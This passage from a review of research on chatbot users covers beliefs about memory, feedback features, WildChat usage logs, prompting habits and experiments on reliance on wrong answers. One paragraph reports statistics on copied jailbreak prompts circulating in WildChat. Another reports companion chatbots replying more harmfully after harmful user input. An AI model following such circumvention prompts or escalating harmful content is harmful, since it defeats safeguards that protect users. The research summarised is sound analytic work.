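- Memory is further training. On this view, a user's chats become part of the model, and other people might one day see what was in them.
- The system processes conversations as it goes, by piling up earlier text or by summarising it and keeping selected points in a separate store. People with some technical background often held this view, and the version with a separate store is the closest to how the feature works.
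- "I don't know." Participants admitted this regardless of their technical background. One AI researcher had never used the feature, and another participant was unsure whether it existed.

These mistaken beliefs are understandable, because earlier chatbots kept no memory between conversations, and a company can store a memory for one user while also training a model on the same chats. Someone who expects a chatbot not to retain what they say may tell it things they would otherwise hold back. Zhang and colleagues consider such disclosures likely but did not observe any.

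Participants described removing names from text before pasting it in, or keeping bank details and unpublished research out of the conversation. One rejected memory entirely and wanted each task to be independent of the last. Another could delete a memory on the screen but doubted that this removed it from the company's database. A delete button that only hid the entry would be a false affordance that users could not detect.

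Some of the protections people wished for already existed. One participant imagined something like a browser's incognito window, which Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's products had. Another had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Discussions of discoverability usually concern features that makers want people to find or abilities they would rather people didn't find, not protective functions like these that users overlook.

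The participants were mostly students, none older than 27. Eighteen interviews can show that a belief exists and how its parts fit together, but not how common it is, especially among schoolchildren or older adults.

### What users report to the maker

The interface also affects how users report the faults or dangers they discover. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, mainly to learn about people who had given feedback through the product. At the time, users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, add a written comment, or regenerate an answer and rate the second version against the first.

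More people had used the easier feedback methods. 76.0% had used the thumbs buttons, 62.9% had given ratings after regenerating a response, and 29.0% had written comments. Cooper and Zafiroglu analyse the design with Davis and Chouinard's six mechanisms. In their reading, it encourages quick, frequent, individual feedback about performance, discourages discussion among users, and refuses any later change to submitted feedback. It also demands that people use ChatGPT before they can comment, which excludes anyone affected by the system who doesn't use it.

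By their own account, respondents rarely reported harm. The 152 people who had written comments chose their motives for the most recent one from a list, and each person's main motive counted for more in the scores. Contributing to AI development scored 159, reporting a technical problem scored 74, and expressing a social or ethical concern scored 32. OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms when it launched ChatGPT, and had run a competition for them with $500 in credits as prizes.

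Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute the gap to the design of the feedback features, but the evidence for this is thin. The comment window had a checkbox for harmful answers, which gave users some prompt to report them. Perhaps most of these people had encountered more bugs than harms. Only a comparison with a different feedback form could distinguish between the two explanations.

Some users also gave no feedback because they had not noticed the buttons. Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had given none, 27 did not know that they could, although the buttons were perceptible in Gaver's sense.

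The frequency figures warrant more caution. Of those who used the thumbs buttons, 53.3% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu could not check this because they had no access to OpenAI's records. Their sample was also unusual. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, only 12 were 55 or older, and 41.0% had gone beyond casual use of AI or data science tools before they tried ChatGPT. Other surveys that spring found that about 15% of US adults had used ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 44% of them used it by 2026. The newer users may complain about different things, or not at all.

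About a fifth of the respondents had also shared feedback outside the product. Of these 103 people, 42 had posted on Twitter (now X), 17 on Reddit and 17 on Discord, while 10 had contacted OpenAI directly. A thumbs-down goes only to the company, but other users can read a public post, check whether the problem is real, and try the same prompt.

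## Usage logs that show how people explore a chatbot

A usage log records what people typed and when, so it does not depend on their memory as a survey does. Logs are therefore better for testing the prediction that users settle early, but they do not show why people typed what they did, and the companies behind the popular chatbots keep most logs private.

The main public exception is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free in return for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Users needed no account, so anyone who wants to follow a single person through the data has to treat each address as a person.

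An address only roughly identifies a user, since a household can share one address and one person can appear under several. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) often found near-identical story prompts under different addresses, and thought the simplest explanation was one person changing networks. WildChat's users were also unusual, since they had come to a site known mainly to developers and agreed to have their chats published. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which examines personal disclosures in the data, warns that the arrangement may have attracted sensitive or disallowed tasks.

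### Separating the wording from the task

Suppose someone types "Please write a poem about rain" on Monday and "Please write a program that sorts names" on Tuesday. The task has changed completely, but the way of asking has not. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, separated the two by assigning every word of a request to one of four parts:

- the request itself ("write a poem about rain")
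- context, such as a pasted article to summarise
- a role for the chatbot, such as a language teacher
- the remaining wording, which could carry any request ("Please ...")

A human annotator labelled a small batch of examples by hand, and the team trained two language models on it. The models then labelled new examples, the annotator resolved their disagreements, and the team added the results to the training data. After three rounds and 762 examples, agreement between the models had risen from 57% to 87%, and the smaller model labelled the rest. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with a human reader. The finished dataset has 211,414 requests, mainly in English, and excludes plain questions of fact, which are a very common use of chatbots.

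In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, the same three researchers used these labels to follow 7,955 users through 139,535 sessions. Of these users, 2,032 were "core users" with at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. The rest had at least four sessions. The analysis covers only the first message of each session, so it misses anything people learned by rewording a request later in the conversation.

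Zhu and colleagues used an embedding model to measure how much two texts differ. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so identical texts have a distance of 0. For each new session, they calculated its average distance from the few sessions just before it and its distance from the most similar earlier session.

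Both distances shrank as users gained experience. After 15 to 20 sessions, the distance from a new wording to its nearest predecessor was 20 to 30% of its initial value. Requests also became more alike, but more slowly. Different users' wordings did not converge. They were about 0.156 apart on average, regardless of how many sessions the users had completed, while one user's successive wordings were 0.08 to 0.11 apart.

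### Few ways of asking, many things to ask for

The team then counted types. A request or a wording counted as a new type if it lay more than 0.125 from every type the user had already produced. With *i* as the session number, these curves fit the averages for the core users:

task types ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

wording types ≈ 1.004 · ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

At session 20, the line for tasks gives 0.645 × 20 + 0.898, or about 13.8. For wording, ln(20.768) is about 3.03, which gives about 3.5 types.

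| Session | Task types so far | Wording types so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

By then, the average user adds a new task type about every 1.5 sessions but a new wording type only about once every 21 sessions. This difference remained when Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.075 to 0.175.

People became more repetitive over time. The distance between their neighbouring sessions declined steadily, and this decline almost disappeared when the team shuffled each user's sessions into random order. The flattening curve is weaker evidence that people settled, because a user who arrived with four fixed ways of asking and picked among them at random would also show new ones less and less often, producing much the same curve.

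### Habits formed early, or brought along

Users tended to reuse wording from their first five sessions. Zhu and colleagues tracked 13 words and phrases that reflect how a person addresses the chatbot. Users who had written "please" in those first sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, a ratio of 11.5. Across the 13 items, the ratio ranged from 5.7 for "I" to 49.4 for "hi". For comparison, the team also tested the letter "b" and the comma, which carry no particular attitude, and got ratios of 2.2 and 2.4.

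An obvious explanation is that polite people are polite in both early and late sessions. The team tried to account for this with a regression that gives each user a separate baseline, and early use still had a large effect. But whether someone wrote "please" in their first five sessions is also fixed for each user, so the regression cannot properly separate a habit formed in those sessions from one the person already had. The team accepts that its data cannot support causal claims, though it describes early sessions as "priming" later ones.

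Users who varied their wording more early on also kept using the chatbot longer. Each 0.01 increase in the average distance between a user's first few wordings was associated with roughly 5 to 6% more remaining days of use. Experimenting may have helped these users find reasons to stay, but they may equally have arrived with more varied needs, which would explain both the variety and the longer use. Pushing new users to vary their phrasing might therefore not make them stay longer.

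Some users changed their wording when the model changed. WildChat's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 services had the same interface, and 246 people held more than three sessions with each. Their last few wordings with GPT-3.5 were close to one another, but their first few with GPT-4 were noticeably further from those, typically by 0.1 to 0.2. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration.

That interpretation goes a little beyond the measurement, which shows that people moved away from their old wording but not that they tried a range of new ones. A user who swapped one fixed formula for another would get the same score. The comparison also lacks a group who stayed with GPT-3.5 over the same period. And GPT-4 was not new to all of these users, since Zhao and colleagues had offered it before suspending the service from July to October 2023 for lack of money. Still, only the model offered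 in the chat window had changed, so the result at least suggests that news of a different model can lead people to change their usual wording.

### Is there an agency paradox?

Zhu and colleagues' main finding, which they call an "agency paradox", is that an interface that lets people write anything may leave them less inclined to explore. They argue that a chatbot gives a passable answer to almost any wording, so users get no sign that another wording would have worked better.

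The logs are consistent with this account, but they do not show whether the freedom of an empty text box itself reduces exploration, because every user had the same box. Testing that would require a comparison with a more structured interface.

The wording that settles in this analysis is the phrasing around a request, such as "please" or "can you help me". The analysis leaves out the context users supply, which usually matters much more for getting a good answer. *Show or Tell?* found that long-term users' first sessions consisted mostly of bare requests, while by their twentieth they more often combined a request with background material. Their prompts therefore did develop, in the way that probably helps most, and settled wording doesn't show that a user has stopped learning.

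New types of task also kept appearing at an almost constant rate, so the study does not show that people stop finding uses for the chatbot. But it doesn't quite show that they keep finding them either, because it counts each cluster of similar texts as a task type. A story about dragons and a story about a football club may well count as two types, although the user has discovered only that the chatbot writes stories.

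Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used broader categories. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and had a language model assign each conversation one of nine purposes, such as summarising, and one of thirty subject areas. Between the first and last quarters of their active days, users at every level of activity reduced the number of different purposes and subjects by about 10 to 30%. Design theory predicts this narrowing. But when they repeated the analysis on WildChat, users with low or middling activity widened their range, and the most active showed no significant change.

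The Copilot result is probably a better guide to ordinary users than WildChat, because Microsoft could identify people by logins and cookies and the sample came from a mainstream product. WildChat's users, even the occasional ones, most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. The narrowing could still partly result from how variety is counted, since people who have fewer conversations in a period have fewer chances to show it.

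People who use a chatbot for a narrow range of tasks have not always failed to discover others, and some are exploring within a single use that suits them. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of the English conversations in WildChat's first release involved fiction, much of it from a small number of very active people. One user returned to the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations, changing details such as a scarf or a parent. Gupta and colleagues suspect that such users often enjoy the endless variations. Deshmukh and colleagues reconstructed how story prompts descended from one another and found that 94.2% of the revised prompts had their closest ancestor in a different conversation.

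### Heavy users and the "capability overhang"

Companies have far more usage data than WildChat contains, and they have begun to publish selected figures. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer) as the median user. The difference per message was almost threefold, so much of the gap presumably comes from heavy users sending more messages.

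Reasoning tokens are a doubtful measure of discovery, because hard questions use more of them than easy ones. A request for a birthday greeting uses few tokens, but that doesn't mean the person has overlooked a capability. OpenAI calls the measure only one proxy for depth of use. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because the same document promotes its programme for bringing AI into countries' schools, businesses and public services.

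It also reports that among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, in a given month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Some of them had probably never noticed the tools, while others had no spreadsheet to analyse or had an employer who disapproved, but usage logs don't distinguish between these reasons.

Product design may also affect how much people delegate to an AI. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared its ordinary chat products with Claude Code, which is built for longer independent work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat products, but the median Claude Code session for the same purpose contained a single human prompt. People using Claude Code also left more decisions to the AI when both products used the same model.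 This suggests that the product matters as well as the model, although people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason. It also means that prompts are becoming a less complete record of what users do, and Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture this activity.

### Do people get better with practice?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier edition of the same series, provides the best evidence that users learn with experience. It compared conversations from one week in February 2026 between people who had signed up at least six months earlier and everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 after further controls for the model, the type of use and the country. These users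 also spread their requests over slightly more tasks and were more likely to refine an answer over several turns.

The controls address the possibility that experienced users merely bring easier tasks, but Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations that remain open. People who signed up early may have been more technical from the start, which would be a cohort effect. Less successful users may also have left, which would be survivorship. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 80%. If everyone in the weaker half quits within six months, the average success rate among active users rises from 70% to 80%, even though nobody has learned anything.

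Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same individuals over time, so they could better separate changes in people's behavior from changes in who was using Copilot. Among all users, the share of simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% over six months, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this shift came from newcomers who arrived with different habits, rather than from people learning to do more ambitious things. Individuals changed little, and those who became heavy users had behaved differently from other users since their earliest conversations. Individual users' task completion rates rose by only 0 to 2%, and the differences between light and heavy users were roughly ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

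This makes lasting differences between people the more likely explanation for much of Anthropic's gap, but it does not rule out learning. People may learn less from six months with a 2024 search assistant than from a year with a far more capable model, and some individuals may improve much more than the average.

Both companies used a language model to judge success instead of asking users. In Anthropic's data, Claude judged its own conversations, so a confident error that nobody noticed could count as a success. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, two people who checked a sample of conversations by hand agreed with each other on only 62% of them. The researchers therefore treat "completed" mainly as a sign that the user had a concrete task. Either measure could rise while users were accepting more wrong answers.

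### Harmful requests over a user's history

Researchers could also use logs to study whether people move towards harmful requests as they learn what a chatbot will do. So far, they have mainly used WildChat to calculate overall rates. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers over it. At least one flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, and both flagged 3.73%. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.51% were sexual, and much of this was probably fiction. Deshmukh and colleagues classed 43.5% of the story prompts in a later, larger release as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat overall. An explicit story written for private reading may harm nobody, so these rates are a poor measure of unsafe use.

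The monthly figures show that a hidden affordance can shrink quickly. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies were toxic more often than users' messages were. After June the rate for replies fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update to its models. The chat window gave no sign of the change, so users who had learned in spring what the chatbot would write had to learn again in summer.

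Many attempts to get around the model's restrictions were exact copies of prompts already circulating online. Among the seven most common, the one with the most users appeared 2,337 times from 531 addresses, and another appeared 3,903 times from only 211. This is good evidence that such prompts spread by copying, since hundreds of people evidently did not write the same long text independently. It is less clear how well the prompts worked. The most widely shared of the seven had the lowest success rate, 15.83%, where an attempt counted as a success if a classifier flagged the reply.

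Researchers can sometimes trace the conversations from a single hashed IP address. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for searching chat logs, retraces an earlier study of journalists who had used the chatbot to paraphrase existing articles. Selecting one address retrieved all 15 conversations that the study had analysed. This example doesn't show how often people's requests change for the worse.

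*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) covers dialogues with companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance. Extremely harmful content appeared in 26.78% of the dialogues and became more frequent over the months. Users introduced the vast majority of it, and the chatbots' replies then became more harmful than usual. But people chose to share these dialogues, and they may prefer to share shocking ones. The increase was also measured by calendar month, so it could come entirely from new users, as most of the change among Copilot users did. To find out whether individual users introduce more harmful content over time, researchers would have to follow the same accounts from their first conversation, and companies hold most of the records needed.

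## Experiments on what users take from a chatbot's answers

A usage log rarely shows whether someone believed a wrong answer. In an experiment, researchers can ask questions with known answers, control what the chatbot's reply looks like, and record what the user concludes. This lets them count how often people accept mistakes and test which features of a reply make this more likely.

### Measuring reliance

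Two fractions describe the two ways of going wrong:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers given

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers given

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. For each question, the user either accepts the chatbot's answer or rejects it and works alone, which gives the right answer half the time. The user then reads about chatbot errors and becomes more cautious about every answer.

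| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 25% |
| Questions the user works out alone | 14 | 30 |
| Right answers among those | 7 | 15 |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 75% |

Overreliance has fallen by 20 percentage points, yet the user now gets more questions wrong. Setting aside four more wrong answers gained two correct ones, but setting aside twelve more right answers lost six. If *a* is the user's chance of being right alone, extra caution pays off only when

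*a* × (extra wrong answers set aside) > (1 − *a*) × (extra right answers set aside)

A user who is right 80% of the time alone would benefit slightly from the same change, gaining 3.2 right answers (0.8 × 4) and losing 2.4 (0.2 × 12). The weaker user needs to get better at telling good answers from bad ones. Discarding the same four wrong answers and no additional right ones would have raised their accuracy to 81%. General caution also does more harm as chatbots improve, because a larger share of the answers it leads people to discard are right.

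Most experiments record only whether the user's final answer matches the chatbot's. The matches include users who would have given that answer anyway, so differences in match rates between groups are more informative than any single rate. With yes-or-no questions, a user who disagrees with a correct chatbot answer is always wrong, so underreliance lowers accuracy even more than in the table.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

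Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud as they answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they agreed with it in nine. Participants therefore underrelied on ChatGPT in 3% of the tasks it got right and overrelied on it in 69% of those it got wrong, though these rates are only a rough indication because the numbers are small.

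The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some participants were reassured because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

Checking sources helped more. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. A participant accepted ChatGPT's figure, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the wrong board size. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and they had checked sources in seven of them.

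Nine of the 16 also thought that ChatGPT's replies described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. This belief is risky because the supporting details in a reply are also generated text and may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 US adults online and gave each eight yes-or-no questions with replies from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies were a single sentence, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both. Kim and colleagues had registered the design and analysis in advance. The last column of the table below shows their results reweighted for a system that is right 80% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

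| Added to the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if 80% of answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced overreliance by ten points and made people somewhat more willing to accept right answers. Sources alone gave the best results in the experiment, but combining them with explanations would give better results with a more accurate system, for the same reason that caution backfired in the worked example.

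Explanations also made participants less likely to write a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong. Participants wrote one 65% of the time when a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of the time when it came with an explanation. For right answers, the figures were 71% and 28%. This fits the prediction that a reply that looks adequate removes the reason to explore further.

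Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. More careful people may click more, so the difference may not be due to the sources. Almost two thirds of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, even though the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots have also cited pages that do not exist or do not support their claims, and Kim and colleagues suspect that such links could make a bad answer look more trustworthy.

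Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory replies 69.7% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83.3% of the time. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and each one belonged to a particular question, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

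### Wording that admits doubt

An explanation adds information as well as fluent prose, so its effect does not show the effect of wording alone. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, changed only the opening words of answers. The 404 participants, all in the United States, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of them wrong, and could also use any other resource. Of these three groups, one saw plain answers. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

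| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The group without AI never saw the search engine's answers but still matched them 58.4% of the time, which shows how much agreement is coincidence. This group searched the web for 92.9% of questions, while people with plain AI answers reported doing so for only 19.1%. They had largely replaced their own searches with the AI's answers, which were worse.

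Of the two wordings, only first-person doubt improved accuracy significantly over plain answers. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so the evidence for using "I" is weaker than this result alone suggests. Any difference may come from how people interpreted the phrases. More people blamed the system's own limitations when they saw first-person doubt (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal doubt), while those who saw impersonal doubt more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

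In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, opening an answer with an expression of doubt reduced overreliance from about 56% to 48% and raised underreliance from about 8% to 11%. This was a clear improvement because half the answers were wrong. If the same rates held for a system that was right 80% of the time, people would be about 82% accurate with or without the expression of doubt. But Kim and colleagues added the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. Expressing doubt mostly on wrong answers should help more, provided the model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

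*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found much larger effects in trivia questions. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time when it began with "I'm sure it's". Every percentage listed is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between doubt and confidence is too wide to be chance. The effect may have been smaller in the medical experiment because a paragraph with citations followed the doubtful opening and restored much of the confidence it had removed.

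A company may still hesitate to have its chatbot express doubt, because people who saw answers expressing doubt in the first person were less inclined to use the system again. They scored 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers.

### Warmth and the decision to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied a chatbot's tone while keeping the facts the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with an embedded chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Some participants saw neutral replies, while others saw the same replies rewritten with emojis and emotional language, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

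The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (log-odds increase of 0.72, standard error 0.33, p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to almost a fourfold one.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. Their results don't establish this, because the effect for right answers was almost the same size (0.66) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A simpler interpretation is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no clear effect on participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but this is compatible with greater agreement because people who rejected the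 chatbot's choice could still pick another wrong option. The analysis also adjusted for opinions that participants gave after seeing the replies, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and warmth may have influenced those opinions.

This is fairly good evidence that a conversational manner raises reliance, as predicted, but not all the evidence supports this. In an earlier quiz experiment, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that a polite AI made people less susceptible to its false answers. Politeness differs from enthusiasm, however, and an emoji may have effects that a courteous phrase does not.

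The results on checking are stronger. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they looked. Participants evidently checked from habit, because nothing in the reply showed when checking was necessary.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites, although the researchers measured trust after the task, which could itself have affected it. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting other AI tools did, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to verify answers. However, a given participant was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual. The difference in accuracy was between people who used these tools more and people who used them less, and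 may have little to do with consulting the tools.

Web searches may have helped so little because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as right and 2000 as wrong, even though Estonia had given internet access a legal basis in 2000. Some people who accepted 2000 as the answer therefore had a reasonable case for it.

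### How far laboratory rates apply to everyday use

The Theta experiment used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so overreliance rates of 70 or 80% do not mean that people accept that share of chatbot errors in everyday use. When answers came with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than with right ones, probably because the wrong ones matched their own guesses.

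Participants also saw far more errors than current chatbots usually make on simple factual questions. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the system was. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions that chatbots had recently failed, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves. If errors are rarer in daily use, people may be less alert to them, and a short experiment with many errors cannot measure that.

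The tasks are short and the stakes are low. The median participant in the Theta experiment finished in about 15 minutes and received $3.75. Someone with a worrying symptom would probably check more carefully than someone paid to answer trivia. But a participant whose only task is to find the right answer may be more vigilant than an office worker trying to finish a letter, so the experiments could either understate or overstate how much people check. The setting also matters. Participants opened sources in 63.8% of cases when a researcher watched them think aloud, but in 25.8% when they worked alone online. Recruitment can distort results too. Yazan and colleagues report that most people abandoned their survey after learning that they had to install a browser extension.

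### A medical study without prepared errors

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used answers that real models generated during the experiment, including any mistakes. They gave 1,298 UK adults each one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a web search or their own knowledge.

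Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned model did just as well as the model users at choosing an action and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

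The transcripts show two places where information went missing:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first loss came from what users typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. People don't always know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would draw them out with questions. This is the instruction gap from design theory, and here a poor prompt could lead someone to stay at home with a brain haemorrhage. Some users also asked narrow questions, such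 as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model could usefully say.

The models also contributed to this loss. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second, larger loss occurred because users often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Users overrelied on the models by accepting wrong suggestions and underrelied on them by dropping correct ones. Random selection would also have caused some of the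 loss, because a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition.

Laypeople may have little basis for making this choice. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate three chatbots' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. For ChatGPT, laypeople, if anything, found the answers that physicians considered more accurate harder to understand. The groups were very small, and the laypeople were about 25 years old on average, but the result illustrates the gulf of evaluation.

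Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Neither their success on a given scenario nor scores on medical exam questions predicted how well real people would do. A company that tested its medical chatbot in either of these ways would have missed most of the problem.

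The three models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the percentages should not be taken as present-day rates. Better questions from a newer model could recover much of what was lost at the first stage. Progress at the second stage is less certain, because it depends on how clearly the model separates its best suggestion from the others and on whether the user believes it. The design also does not show how people behave when the symptoms are their own.

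### Chatbots that represent an organisation

Many people use a chatbot only because it is on the website of their bank, airline or clinic, so they have some reason to treat its answers as the organisation's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

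In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies for evidence on how people respond when an organisation's chatbot produces plausible falsehoods. They report no experiment or effect size of their own. They found few direct studies of these chatbots in real use, so most of their evidence comes from related settings such as product search, quizzes and medicine (the study by Bean and colleagues). Whether a company's name on the chat window makes people less careful is still largely untested. They also point out that a company may advertise its chatbot as reliable while telling users to check its answers.

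They divide the user's response into three steps: the user may doubt the answer, may try to verify it, and may or may not rely on it. Verification can fail, as it did for the people who opened Theta's sources and still answered wrongly. All 18 studies examined reliance, but by the review's classification only six examined verification and two examined doubt. If a study records only the final decision, researchers cannot distinguish a passenger who never doubted the airline's chatbot from one who searched the site and missed the right page. The first needs a reason to doubt that particular answer, while the second needs a link to the policy.

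Among the cues the review covers, general warnings that AI can make mistakes have the weakest support. More specific information looks more promising. In one set of experiments across three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately. An airline could, for example, tell customers that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong. None of the 18 studies compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people are more careful about a refund deadline than about a departure gate.

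## Experiments on disclaimers, warnings and friction

Most chatbots keep a line of small type on the screen saying that the system can make mistakes. It doesn't interrupt users, costs the company almost nothing and is probably the safety cue they see most often. Unlike a refusal, a warning doesn't withhold the answer, so it only works if users act on it. Researchers who study warnings on medicines, pesticides and machinery have a model of the points at which a warning can fail.

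### The stages of a warning

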